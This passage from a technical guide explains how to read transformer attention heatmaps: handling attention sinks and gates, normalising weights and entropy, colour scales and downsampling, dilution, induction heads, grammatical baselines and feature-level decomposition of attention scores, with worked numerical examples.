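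Dropping every punctuation column for this reason would be a mistake. Without the newline columns, a reader would miss the line break that carried the confidence information in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment and the newlines that Luger and colleagues' line-width head relies on.

Su and colleagues' survey gives a common numerical test, which counts a token as a sink if its column total exceeds the average column total by some large factor, such as 1,000. With that factor, no token can pass in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, because each row sums to 1, so the average column total is exactly 1 and no column can total more than the number of rows. A smaller factor solves this problem, but the test still measures only weight, not content. A very short value vector is better evidence that a bright punctuation column is a sink.

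### Removing the sink from a map

The most common remedy is to drop the sink column and rescale the remaining weights. This shows where the head gets its content, but hides how little content there may be. If another row has weights of 0.998 on the first token, 0.0015 on the previous token and 0.0005 on a token 40 back, the last two become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. These match the worked example, where the weights before rescaling were a hundred times larger.

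Removing the sink and rescaling each row's remaining weights to sum to 1 can distort an average over rows. Suppose one row has 0.99 on the sink and 0.01 on a distant token, and another has 0.20 on the sink and 0.80 on the previous token. Rescaling each row and then averaging gives 50% distant attention. Adding up the non-sink weights across rows before rescaling gives 0.01 / 0.81, or 1.2%, which is usually closer to what people mean by a head's range.

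(It is also safer to add up the remaining weights than to subtract the sink's weight from one. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.998 becomes 0.996, which doubles the apparent remainder.)

One can instead report the sink weight separately, for example as 80% of attention on the first token and 25% of the remainder on tokens more than 32 positions away. Fu and colleagues measure a head's contribution as one minus its average sink weight. The average hides variation across rows. A head that gives the sink 0.80 in every row has the same average as one that gives it 1.00 in four rows out of five and 0 in the fifth. Sink weight also depends on the text, as with the Llama 2 head that is active mainly on code.

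For heads that are active only occasionally, it can help to exclude rows where nearly all the weight is on the sink, for example more than 0.95 on the first token. The remaining rows show what the head does when it is active, but not how often it is active, so a head that is active in 1% of rows can look as important as one that is always active. The result may also change with the cut-off. With any method, reporting the sink mass and the share of excluded rows next to the range shows readers how much of the map the range describes.

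### Learned sink terms and output gates

Some newer models give attention heads a built-in way to do nothing, which changes how to read their maps. One design adds a learned sink term to the softmax, which takes a share of the attention weight but belongs to no token and has no value vector. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this design, and Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 as another example.

A sink term has exactly the same effect as ordinary softmax followed by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Call the scores in a row x₁, x₂ and so on, let Z be the sum of e raised to each score, and let s be the sink's score. The weight on token j is then

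e^(xⱼ) / (Z + e^s) = [e^(xⱼ) / Z] × [Z / (Z + e^s)].

The first bracket is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is the same for every token in the row, so it acts as a gate. Dividing its top and bottom by Z gives 1 / (1 + e^(s − ln Z)), which is the sigmoid of ln Z − s.

The row for "bark" had scores of 2, 0 and 1, so Z was 11.11. With a sink score of 3, the denominator becomes 11.11 + 20.09 = 31.19. The three weights are 0.24, 0.03 and 0.09, the sink gets the remaining 0.64, and the gate is 0.36. Dividing the three weights by 0.36 gives back the original 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A good match activates the head. For example, if the score for "Dogs" rises from 2 to 5, Z becomes 152.1 and the gate rises to 0.88.

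Fu and colleagues derive the same formula for a sink on the first token, with s as the first token's score and Z as the sum over the other tokens. There it is an approximation, because the first token's value vector is close to zero but not exactly zero. For the worked example, this gives three designs that produce the same output with different maps:

| Design | First token | Previous token | Token 40 back | Row total | Gate |
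|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, sink on first token | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | none |
| Learned sink term | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | none (the sink term takes 0.80) |
| Separate output gate | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If a model has a learned sink term, the attention rows that the software returns may not sum to one. Wang notes that Hugging Face's version of gpt-oss drops the sink's column after the softmax, so the row-sum check fails even when nothing is wrong. The missing weight is what the sink term received. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang measured 48% of the weight on the sink term in the sliding-window layers and 34% in the global ones. The first token received 0.3% in the sliding-window layers. Dividing each row by its total gives the map without the sink.

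**With an output gate**, the rows sum to one and the bright column may be gone, but the map no longer shows whether the head was doing anything. The model computes the gate separately, from the residual stream at the query position, and applies it after attention. Qwen3-Next and its successors have such gates, as do the global layers of Kimi K3. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, which had one gate per head, the average gate value was 0.172, so a typical head passed on about a sixth of its output. Comparing such a map with one from an ungated model requires saving the gate values and multiplying each row by its gate. Some models have a separate gate for every entry of the head's output, so no single number can scale the row correctly.

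A sink term multiplies all the weights in a row by the same number, which leaves their proportions unchanged, so it can't help a head distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to pick out the relevant document from as many as 10,000. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, because the irrelevant documents together took nearly all the weight. Adding a sink term that adjusted to the length barely helped. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents was effective, and this does change the proportions.

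### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in their 15-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One per head, on its output | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
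| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

Only two of these gates removed most of the sink. Both can replace it because they depend on the query position, act on each head separately and can close almost completely. A gate on the value vectors can't fully replace the sink, because it depends on the attended token and not on whether the head's output is useful at the current position. That gate still removed most of the massive activations, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without them.

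Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models. Gates that depended on the current residual stream cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5% when each entry had its own gate, and to 6.4% when each head had one. With a single gate for all heads, the share was 31.2%, and with gates that ignored the input, it stayed above 41%.

Wang's results for value gates are similar at a smaller scale. In the 124-million-parameter model, the first token received 6.0% of the attention weight with no gate, 3.7% with one kind of gate on the value vectors, and 7.1% with another. A learned sink term reduced it to 0.5%.

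Rizwan and colleagues, however, got no clear effect from a gate on the output of attention. In their tiny models, the first token's share fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a smaller difference than that between three runs of the ungated model, which ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates had an average value of 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' fully trained model, so training had not closed them. A gated model can still have a sink, so it is worth measuring the first token's share before treating the model's raw map as free of sinks.

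## Putting rows, heads and layers on one scale

Removing the sink does not make the remaining weights comparable across rows, because an early row divides a total of 1 among a few tokens and a late row divides it among thousands. At position 10, a weight of 0.1 is what each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. At position 1,000, an even spread would give each token 0.001, so a weight of 0.1 is 100 times the even share.

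### Weights relative to an even spread

If attention at position i were spread evenly, each token would get a weight of 1/i, so the simplest correction is to multiply each weight by i. In a sliding-window layer, the multiplier is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Removing the sink from the map lowers the multiplier by one. A result of 1 means no preference. In the row for "bark", the weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 become 2.0, 0.27 and 0.73, so only "Dogs" gets more than an even share.

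This ratio is also biased, because it can rise with position even when a head behaves the same way in every row. If a head always gives the previous token a weight of 0.9, the ratio is 9 at position 10 and 900 at position 1,000. Raw weights describe that head better, but the ratio is more useful for deciding whether a faint cell in a long row reflects a preference.

### Entropy

Entropy describes how spread out a whole row is:

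H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j, and zero weights add nothing. H is 0 when one token has all the weight and log i when the head spreads its weight evenly over i tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and e^H gives an effective number of tokens. The row for "bark" has an entropy of 0.83 nats, or about 2.3 effective tokens out of 3.

The effective token count calculated from an entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, found that some heads settle at an entropy near 1 and others near 10. Those are effective counts of about 2 and 1,024 tokens if the entropy is in bits (base 2), or about 3 and 22,000 if it is in nats (base e). The longest texts in their main comparison had 16,000 tokens, so bits seem more likely.

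Normalised entropy, H / log i, divides a row's entropy by its maximum possible value. An entropy of 3 nats, equivalent to even attention over about 20 tokens, is 0.87 of the maximum over 32 tokens but 0.36 of the maximum over 4,096. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) needed this correction in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* to compare attention entropy on two datasets in a transformer for tabular data. Each head had 4 positions to attend to on one dataset and 35 on the other, so the maximum entropies differed by a factor of 2.6.

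In their model every row has the same maximum, so it makes no difference whether one normalises before or after averaging the rows. With causal masking it does. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly in every row of a 4,096-token text. Its average entropy is 7.32 nats, because the earlier rows have fewer tokens, and dividing by log 4,096 gives 0.88. Normalising each row by its own log i gives the correct answer, 1. (The first row has to stay out of the average, since log 1 is 0.)

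Even then, normalised entropy depends on the length of the text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) points out that a head attending evenly to k tokens out of n has a normalised entropy of log k / log n. This value falls as the text grows, even if the head attends to the same k tokens. It rises for a head that attends evenly to half the text, from 0.80 in a 32-token text to 0.92 in a 4,096-token text.

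### Four versions and what they leave out

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, used four versions of entropy to study the reasoning that Qwen3 models write during training on maths problems:

| Version | Calculation | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | H | Late rows can score higher just because they have more tokens |
| Normalised | H / log i | The number of tokens: 0.36 is about 20 out of 4,096 or 3.5 out of 32 |
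| Top-k | H of the k largest weights, rescaled to sum to one | All the weight outside the top k |
| Fixed positions | H over the first 256 positions, rescaled | Everything later, including recent text |

Tokens outside the top k can hold most of a row's weight. Suppose a row gives three tokens 0.1 each and divides the other 0.7 equally among 7,000 tokens. The effective count is 3 with k = 3, but about 1,260 for the full row. The right k also depends on input length. For a related comparison at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) set the cut-off at 10,000 positions, after checking that those positions held most of the weight on average.

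Raw and normalised entropy can lead to opposite conclusions about range. Li and colleagues ranked the tokens in each response by entropy and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The high-entropy tokens attended much further back than the low-entropy tokens when ranked by raw entropy, but slightly less far back when ranked by normalised entropy. Raw entropy can rise towards the end of a response, where there is also more distant text to attend to, so the raw ranking partly sorts tokens by position. When Li and colleagues kept only the first 512 tokens of each response, the gap under the raw ranking shrank considerably.

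In all the versions they compared, low-entropy tokens still needed fewer positions to reach a given share of the weight. Entropy measures how many tokens share a row's weight, not where they are. A row has an entropy of 0 whether all its weight is on the previous token or on a token 3,000 positions back.

### The order of averaging

Suppose a head puts all its weight on token 5 in one text and on token 9 in another. Both rows have an entropy of 0. If one averages the maps first, the combined row has 0.5 on each token and an entropy of 0.69, as if the head had divided its attention between two tokens. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute entropy for each sample and then average. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. (Averaging maps from unrelated texts is doubtful anyway, since token 5 is a different word in each.)

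*Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) proves that averaging heads also raises entropy when the heads attend to separate positions. If 32 heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but the average map has an entropy of log 32, or 3.47 nats. Li and colleagues average the heads of a layer before they compute entropy, so some of their high-entropy tokens may be ones where each head is selective but different heads attend to different positions.

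Computing entropy in both orders can separate these cases, as *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) does for image models. In the model trained with its method, entropy per head was lower than in the original model, but entropy after averaging the heads was high, so individual heads concentrate on small regions and together cover much of the image.

Averages can also hide a single important head. If one head in 32 gives a distant token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it nothing, the layer average is about 0.03. Averages can hide trends too. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tracked an attention score for 448 heads while a video generator trained. The average fell from 0.252 to 0.110, but 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488.

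Gollapudi and colleagues found a similar loss when they combined heads in their document-retrieval model. With 5,000 documents, adding up the scores of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the relevant document first for 6% of queries, while at least one of those heads ranked it first for 33%. If all 16 heads ranked documents at random, at least one would put the relevant document first for about 0.3% of queries, so chance alone does not explain the extra cases.

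Taking the largest weight across heads keeps such a head visible, but the chance of an accidental match grows with the number of heads. If each map independently had a 1% chance of showing a high weight on a chosen pair of tokens, the chance that at least one map would show it is 76% for GPT-2 small's 144 maps and almost 100% for a model with 1,152 maps.

A head's average entropy over many texts may also fail to describe its behavior on any one of them. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have an entropy below 0.00001 throughout a text, while in others it fluctuates. The same head can do either, depending on the input.

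### Colour scales and shrunken maps

Plotting software often fits the colour scale to each map separately. If the largest weight in one map is 0.02 and the largest in another is 0.9, both appear in the brightest colour. A shared scale prevents this. *VisQA* (2021), a tool for models that answer questions about images, uses a single-hue scale from 0 to 1 for every head.

On a linear scale from 0 to 1, though, most of a long map is nearly blank. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) instead adds a small constant to the weights, takes logarithms, cuts off extreme values and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. With a floor at 0.001, a weight of 0.01 appears a third of the way up this scale, and a weight of 0.1 appears two thirds of the way up. This makes faint structure visible, but a reader who assumes the scale is linear will read a weight of 0.1 as two thirds of the maximum.

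Colouring by rank is riskier because it can exaggerate small differences. *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021) applies a quantile transform to the attention scores of sentences in medical notes to make its heatmaps more vivid. The transform spreads the scores over a fixed range according to their order, so if 30 sentences all score between 0.032 and 0.035, some still come out deep red.

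For a causal map, a good default is to plot each weight as a multiple of the weight an even spread would give, on a logarithmic scale with a neutral colour at 1. Otherwise the map of a head with no preference seems to fade from top to bottom.

Long maps also have to shrink to fit on a screen. At 512 pixels across, a map of 4,096 tokens has 8 × 8 cells behind each pixel. Suppose a head gives the previous token 0.9 in every row, which makes a diagonal line one cell wide. The result depends on the method:

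- **Averaging each block** gives 7 × 0.9 / 64, or about 0.10, so a strong line looks weak.
- **Keeping every eighth row and column** removes the line completely, because the remaining cells link tokens 0, 8, 16 and so on apart, never 1.
- **Taking the largest weight in each block** keeps 0.9, but a block with one bright cell looks the same as a block full of them.
- **Adding across columns and averaging across rows** gives 0.79, and each row of the small map still sums to one.

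Adding across columns is the safest way to judge how much weight goes where. Taking the largest weight is better for finding isolated cells, which can then be checked at full size.

### Longer texts and softmax dilution

Weights tend to shrink as a text grows, an effect called dilution. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits. Each of the n tokens adds at least e raised to the lowest possible score to the softmax total, so no weight can exceed e^δ / n, where δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. By the same reasoning, no weight can fall below e^(−δ) / n. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, extend the result to any smooth, positive function used in place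 of the exponential, provided it does not depend on the text's length.

How soon this matters depends on the head. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B. A token gets the largest possible weight when it has the highest score and all the others share the lowest. With δ = 5.69, that weight is 296 / (296 + n − 1) in a text of n tokens, which is 0.75 for 100 tokens and 0.07 for 4,000. But δ ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, and the head with the highest δ could still give one token more than 0.99 at 4,000 tokens.

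A lower raw weight in a longer text is therefore weak evidence that a head no longer favors a token. Gollapudi and colleagues' results show why it is useful to compare the raw weight with an even share as well. With 10,000 documents, the relevant one received 0.0018 of the attention in layer 19. That was about 18 times an even share, but it was not enough by itself, and the model named the right document in only 0.2% of queries. Scaling the scores with the number of documents raised the document's share to 0.019, or 190 times an even share, and accuracy rose to more than 16%. Even the higher weight would be almost invisible on a linear heatmap, despite the large improvement in accuracy that came with it.

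Dilution can leave a layer's output unchanged. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) describes a case in which the value matrix removes the content of irrelevant tokens, so adding more of them only shrinks the head's output. A later normalisation step can then restore the output's size.

Entropy can also rise with length for reasons other than dilution. Wang and colleagues plotted average entropy by position for two models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In both, entropy began to climb steeply at about the point where prediction error did. For the model without position encoding, multiplying every score by 1.2 moved that point beyond 4,000 tokens. For the model with rotary encoding, no multiplier they tried moved it much, so something besides dilution was probably involved.

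When models were trained on texts of different lengths, it helps to test them all on texts of the same length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) did this at several lengths and found lower entropy at each one in the models trained on longer texts. Testing each model only at its own training length would have mixed the effect of training length with the effect of test length.

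### Different models

Some differences in entropy between models come from their architecture. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that, among models with small architectural differences, those that normalise their queries and keys, which limits how far scores can spread, put less weight on a planted piece of evidence. Models with sliding-window layers had weaker sinks in their global layers. Either difference can change a comparison of entropy, regardless of how the models use context.

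The number of heads affects layer averages. A single head with a weight of 0.9 adds 0.075 to the average in a layer of 12 heads and 0.014 in a layer of 64. For measures that give one value per layer, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computes the entropy of the values across layers and divides it by the logarithm of the number of layers, so that models of different depths have the same maximum.

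Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ too. If one model's tokeniser keeps "interpretability" as a single token with an attention weight of 0.3 and another's splits it into three tokens with 0.1 each, the second heatmap looks dimmer although the word gets the same share. If a tokeniser split every word into two equally weighted tokens, entropy would rise by 0.69 nats with no change in attention between words. Converting both maps from tokens to words before comparing them corrects for this. The weights are added across the tokens of an attended word, and the rows are averaged across the tokens of an attending word. The even spread then has to be calculated over words instead of tokens.

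### What a figure has to state

A reader can check a heatmap if its caption gives the settings that change the picture. For an invented example:

> This panel shows the last 64 rows of the attention map for head 7 of 32 in layer 20, a global layer, on one text of 4,096 tokens. The first token, whose average weight was 0.61, was removed and the rows were rescaled. Columns were added in blocks of 8, but rows were not combined. Colours show multiples of an even spread on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 500, which is the same for all panels.

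The model's exact version and the text itself also belong with the figure. A plot of entropy needs the base of the logarithm, the maximum used for normalising and the order of averaging as well. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports raw entropies in nats, without smoothing, and states that the maximum differs between the two types of attention it plots. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* gives the full order of averaging. Within each training run, it averages over 300 examples per length, the global layers, the heads and three query positions, then reports the mean and standard deviation across three runs.

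## Identifying patterns that link particular tokens

Once the maps share a scale, their shapes give a first idea of what each head does. A few shapes appear in most transformers, many of them recognisable even in a thumbnail. But heads that follow quite different rules can produce the same line on a heatmap.

### Common shapes

These are the usual patterns, with query positions as rows and key positions as columns:

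| Shape | What the head does | What it is easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagonal | Attends to the current token | |
| Line just below the diagonal | Attends to the previous token | Grammar, since neighbouring words often belong together |
| Parallel line further down | Attends a fixed number of tokens back | Copying, if the text repeats at that interval |
| Vertical stripe | Attends to one token from many positions | An important word, when the token is only a sink |
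| Rows that get paler towards the bottom | Spreads its weight evenly | Weaker attention late in the text |
| Diagonal lines that start where the text repeats itself | Attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence | A fixed distance |

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, counted the heads in BERT that showed several of these patterns, using 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens. Of the model's 144 heads, four gave more than half their weight to the previous token on average. Five did the same with the next token, which appears as a line above the diagonal of the attention map, an area that is blank in a causal model. Some heads in the lowest layers spread their weight so widely that no word typically got more than 10%.

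Many heads show more than one pattern. In one of BERT's heads, direct objects attend to their verbs, but words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator token. Its map is therefore largely a vertical stripe, with the cells linking objects to verbs in a few rows.

### Position or content

The simplest way to test whether a pattern depends on the words is to change them. Vig and Belinkov's variability score, mentioned earlier, does this by comparing a head's attention across many sentences. For each pair of positions, they average the head's weight over the sentences. They then sum the absolute differences between the individual weights and those averages, and divide by twice the total weight. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 0. A head that puts all its weight on one token scores 0.75 if that token appears equally often in each of four positions. They computed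 the score on only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so it could miss a head that responds to content later in the sentence.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, instead swap two blocks of the input and check whether the attention weights move with them. Suppose the last token gives an average weight of 0.08 to the first block and 0.01 to the second. If the weights at the two locations stay the same after the swap, the head follows position. If they become 0.01 and 0.08, the weights have moved with the words, and the head follows content, which the paper calls "symbolic" behavior.

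If moving a token doesn't change its attention score, and replacing the token at a position doesn't change the score there, then all the scores in the row must be the same. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can meet both conditions only if its attention is nearly uniform, by bounding how much the scores in a row can vary. Because a uniform row passes the tests for both conditions, a high result on one test means little without a low result on the other.

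They applied the test to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, with prompts that paired 256 names with colours and then asked for one person's colour. Rotary position encoding rotates some parts of the query and key slowly with distance and others quickly. Heads that followed content relied on the slow parts, while heads that followed position relied on faster ones. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) reaches a compatible result for heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. The direction of their queries and keys barely changes from token to token, so the differences in score come almost entirely from the rotation, and the bright cells in their maps link particular words only by coincidence.

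### Induction heads

The best-understood pattern that does depend on content is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" appears again, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and makes "Sally" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues first described these heads in models with two layers. They found none in models with one, and the mechanism explains why:

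1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" and copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally".
2. In a later layer, the key at "Sally" therefore encodes that the token before it was "Aunt".
3. The query at the second "Aunt" matches that key, so the induction head attends to "Sally".
4. The head copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", where the model predicts the next token.

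In the first layer, no information has moved between positions yet, so the key at "Sally" can't contain any about "Aunt". The second step is another case where a column's label doesn't show what the head responds to, which here is the word before "Sally".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test for this behaviour by drawing 25 random tokens, repeating the sequence four times and putting a start token in front. They measure how much attention weight each token gives to the one that should come next if the sequence repeats, and average this score over ten such texts. Using random tokens lets them exclude a simpler head that attends to any earlier word likely to fit the upcoming text.

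The first copy has no earlier occurrences to match. As *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes, these heads often attend to the first token when the current one has not occurred before, so the left column is bright at the top of the map. From the second copy on, a line appears 24 positions back, one less than the length of the repeated sequence, because the target is the token after the match. If the head spread its attention evenly, each cell on that line would get only 1% to 4%. The fourth copy has three possible targets, 24, 49 and 74 positions back, and a head that divides its weight among them will look weaker on each line than it is.

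A head that always attends 24 tokens back would produce the same line as an induction head. Repeating the test with sequences of 30 tokens distinguishes them, because the induction head's line moves to 29 while the fixed-distance head's stays at 24.

A perfect line in the map meets only half of the definition. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to. This depends on the value vectors, which the map doesn't show, so they test it separately by measuring which tokens the head's output favours. They regret forgetting to include a start token in this test, because without one, some heads that match repetitions in real text get unusually low scores. This fits the no-op account of sinks.

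The evidence that models use these heads comes from removing them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could still contribute to the predictions. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Olsson and colleagues also propose that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, but they describe their evidence for this as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

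Researchers use the term "retrieval head" for a head that picks out relevant content over long distances. Unlike an induction head, it does not need the text to repeat.

### Grammar and the distance baseline

Two 2019 studies compared attention with grammar using dependency relations, in which each word links to a parent. In "chased a cat", for example, "a" links to "cat" and "cat" links to "chased".

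For each of BERT's heads, Clark and colleagues took the word with the most attention as the head's prediction for every word in a collection of newspaper text. For each relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed offset, such as always predicting the word two places to the left. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
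| Determiner ("a" → "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object ("cat" → "chased") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The results are strong for determiners and direct objects, where the heads beat the offset by more than 40 points. For nouns that modify nouns, the head's 70.4% accuracy is no better than always guessing the next word. No single head did well at grammar overall. Clark and colleagues also trained a small parser on all the heads' weights together with information about the words. It found the right parent 77% of the time, compared with 58% for a parser given the words and the distances between them. This is good evidence that BERT's maps contain grammatical information beyond distance, spread over many heads.

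Vig and Belinkov studied GPT-2 small using 100,000 sentences sampled from 10,000 English Wikipedia articles. They used 10,000 of the sentences for the numerical results and searched the full set for examples. They labelled parts of speech and dependency relations with the program spaCy. For each head, they excluded all attention weight on the first token and calculated the share of the remaining weight that connected two tokens in a dependency relation, which they call dependency alignment.

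Heads differed clearly in which parts of speech they attended to. One head in layer 9 put 43% of its attention weight on nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head put more than twice the average share of its weight on that part of speech. The five heads with the largest share on determiners were all in the first four layers, and the five with the largest share on proper nouns were all in the last three.

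The GPT-2 head that aligned most closely with dependency relations was head 11 in layer 4, at 0.42. This is the previous-token head mentioned earlier, which also had the lowest variability, at 0.004. Its alignment score alone does not show that it tracks grammar, because two neighbouring tokens in that corpus have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, so a rule that always picks the previous token would also score 0.42.

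Any claim that a head tracks a dependency should thus have to beat a baseline that uses distance alone. Vig and Belinkov's data make this easy to calculate. The chance of a relation was 0.42 for neighbours, 0.07 for tokens five apart and 0.02 for tokens ten apart. Suppose a head puts half its weight on the previous token, 30% five tokens back and 20% ten tokens back. From distance alone, its expected alignment is

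0.5 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.24.

A measured alignment of 0.24 would not be evidence that a head tracks grammar, but 0.40 would be worth investigating. Similarly, a head that puts all its weight five tokens back and has an alignment of 0.30 is a much better candidate than the highest-scoring head, because 0.30 is more than four times what that distance predicts.

The baseline in Vig and Belinkov's plot is weaker than this. It is the share of all token pairs, at any distance, that are in a relation, so a head could beat it just by attending mostly to nearby tokens. They conclude that alignment is strongest in the middle layers, but the layers with the highest alignment, 2 to 4, are also those whose attention spans the shortest distance, so differences in distance could explain much of the trend.

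Patterns found by reading examples need the same caution. In layer 11, Vig and Belinkov found a head that attends from commas to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia", which probably helps predict the state or country. In these examples, the last piece of the place name is also the previous token, so the head may be responding only to position. Before concluding that it recognises places, one would want to see what it does with commas after other words. Another of their heads is harder to explain by position. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", it attends from the first part of the acronym, "AM", back to "Safety", which supplies the next letter.

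An attention map can look linguistic without reflecting the structure of the sentence. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and still got maps that appeared to have linguistic structure. They judged this by eye rather than measuring it, but it is a good reason to plot a shuffled version of the text next to the real one. If a viewer would explain the shuffled map just as convincingly, the explanation doesn't come from the sentence.

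### What triggers the attention

Passing these tests shows that a head responds to content, but not which content. The second "Aunt" might attend to "Sally" because "Sally" follows an earlier "Aunt", because it is a name, or because it is the name of an aunt. All three would produce high attention in the same cell. The score behind that cell is a single number, so finding the trigger requires breaking the score into its components.

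*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for doing this, which HeadVis later included. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The attention score before the softmax is the dot product of a linear function of the query position's vector and a linear function of the key position's vector. If both vectors are sums of features, the score therefore splits into one term for each pair of a query-position feature and a key-position feature. These terms, plus a constant bias and the contribution of whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, add up to the full score.

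In one example, a prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5 mentions visiting Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". In the attention heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the end of the prompt interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", as the textbook account of induction predicts. But a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the end also interacts with the same kind of feature at "Sue". The two interactions work independently, and the cross terms contribute little.

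With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this. Each entry is the strength of the query feature, times the strength of the key feature, times how well the head's matrices match the two:

| Feature at the second "Mary" ↓ / at "Sue" → | Token after "Mary" (strength 3) | Aunt or uncle's name (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (strength 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Aunt or uncle's name (strength 1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

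The score is 4, and three quarters of it comes from the repetition.

Kamath and colleagues tested the idea on the simpler "Aunt Sally" prompt. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This required changing about 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads take over when some heads stop attending, because freezing the other heads' attention maps more than halved the number they needed to change.

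Kamath and colleagues also looked at the earlier step, in which "Sally" picks up information from "Aunt". The attention scores came mostly from "first name" features at "Sally" and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the token before, even though the step looks like an ordinary previous-token head on a map. So a line below the diagonal can be triggered by content, at least in some texts, but they left the effect of position out of this analysis and can't say how much it added.

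The method explains scores, not weights, so the weight on "Sue" can fall when a competing token is added to the row, even though the table above stays the same. Kamath and colleagues can also list the terms for the competing tokens, including negative ones, but they have to find the important negative ones by hand. The method also can't trace what the autoencoder misses. In a multiple-choice example, they could show that the model attends to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but could not fully explain how that feature got there.

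Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, don't need an autoencoder, but they have to decide beforehand what to look for. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a possible trigger, such as whether an item belongs to the category in the question.
2. Collect many query-key pairs in which the trigger matches and many in which it doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
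3. For each pair, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, and average the resulting tables within each group.
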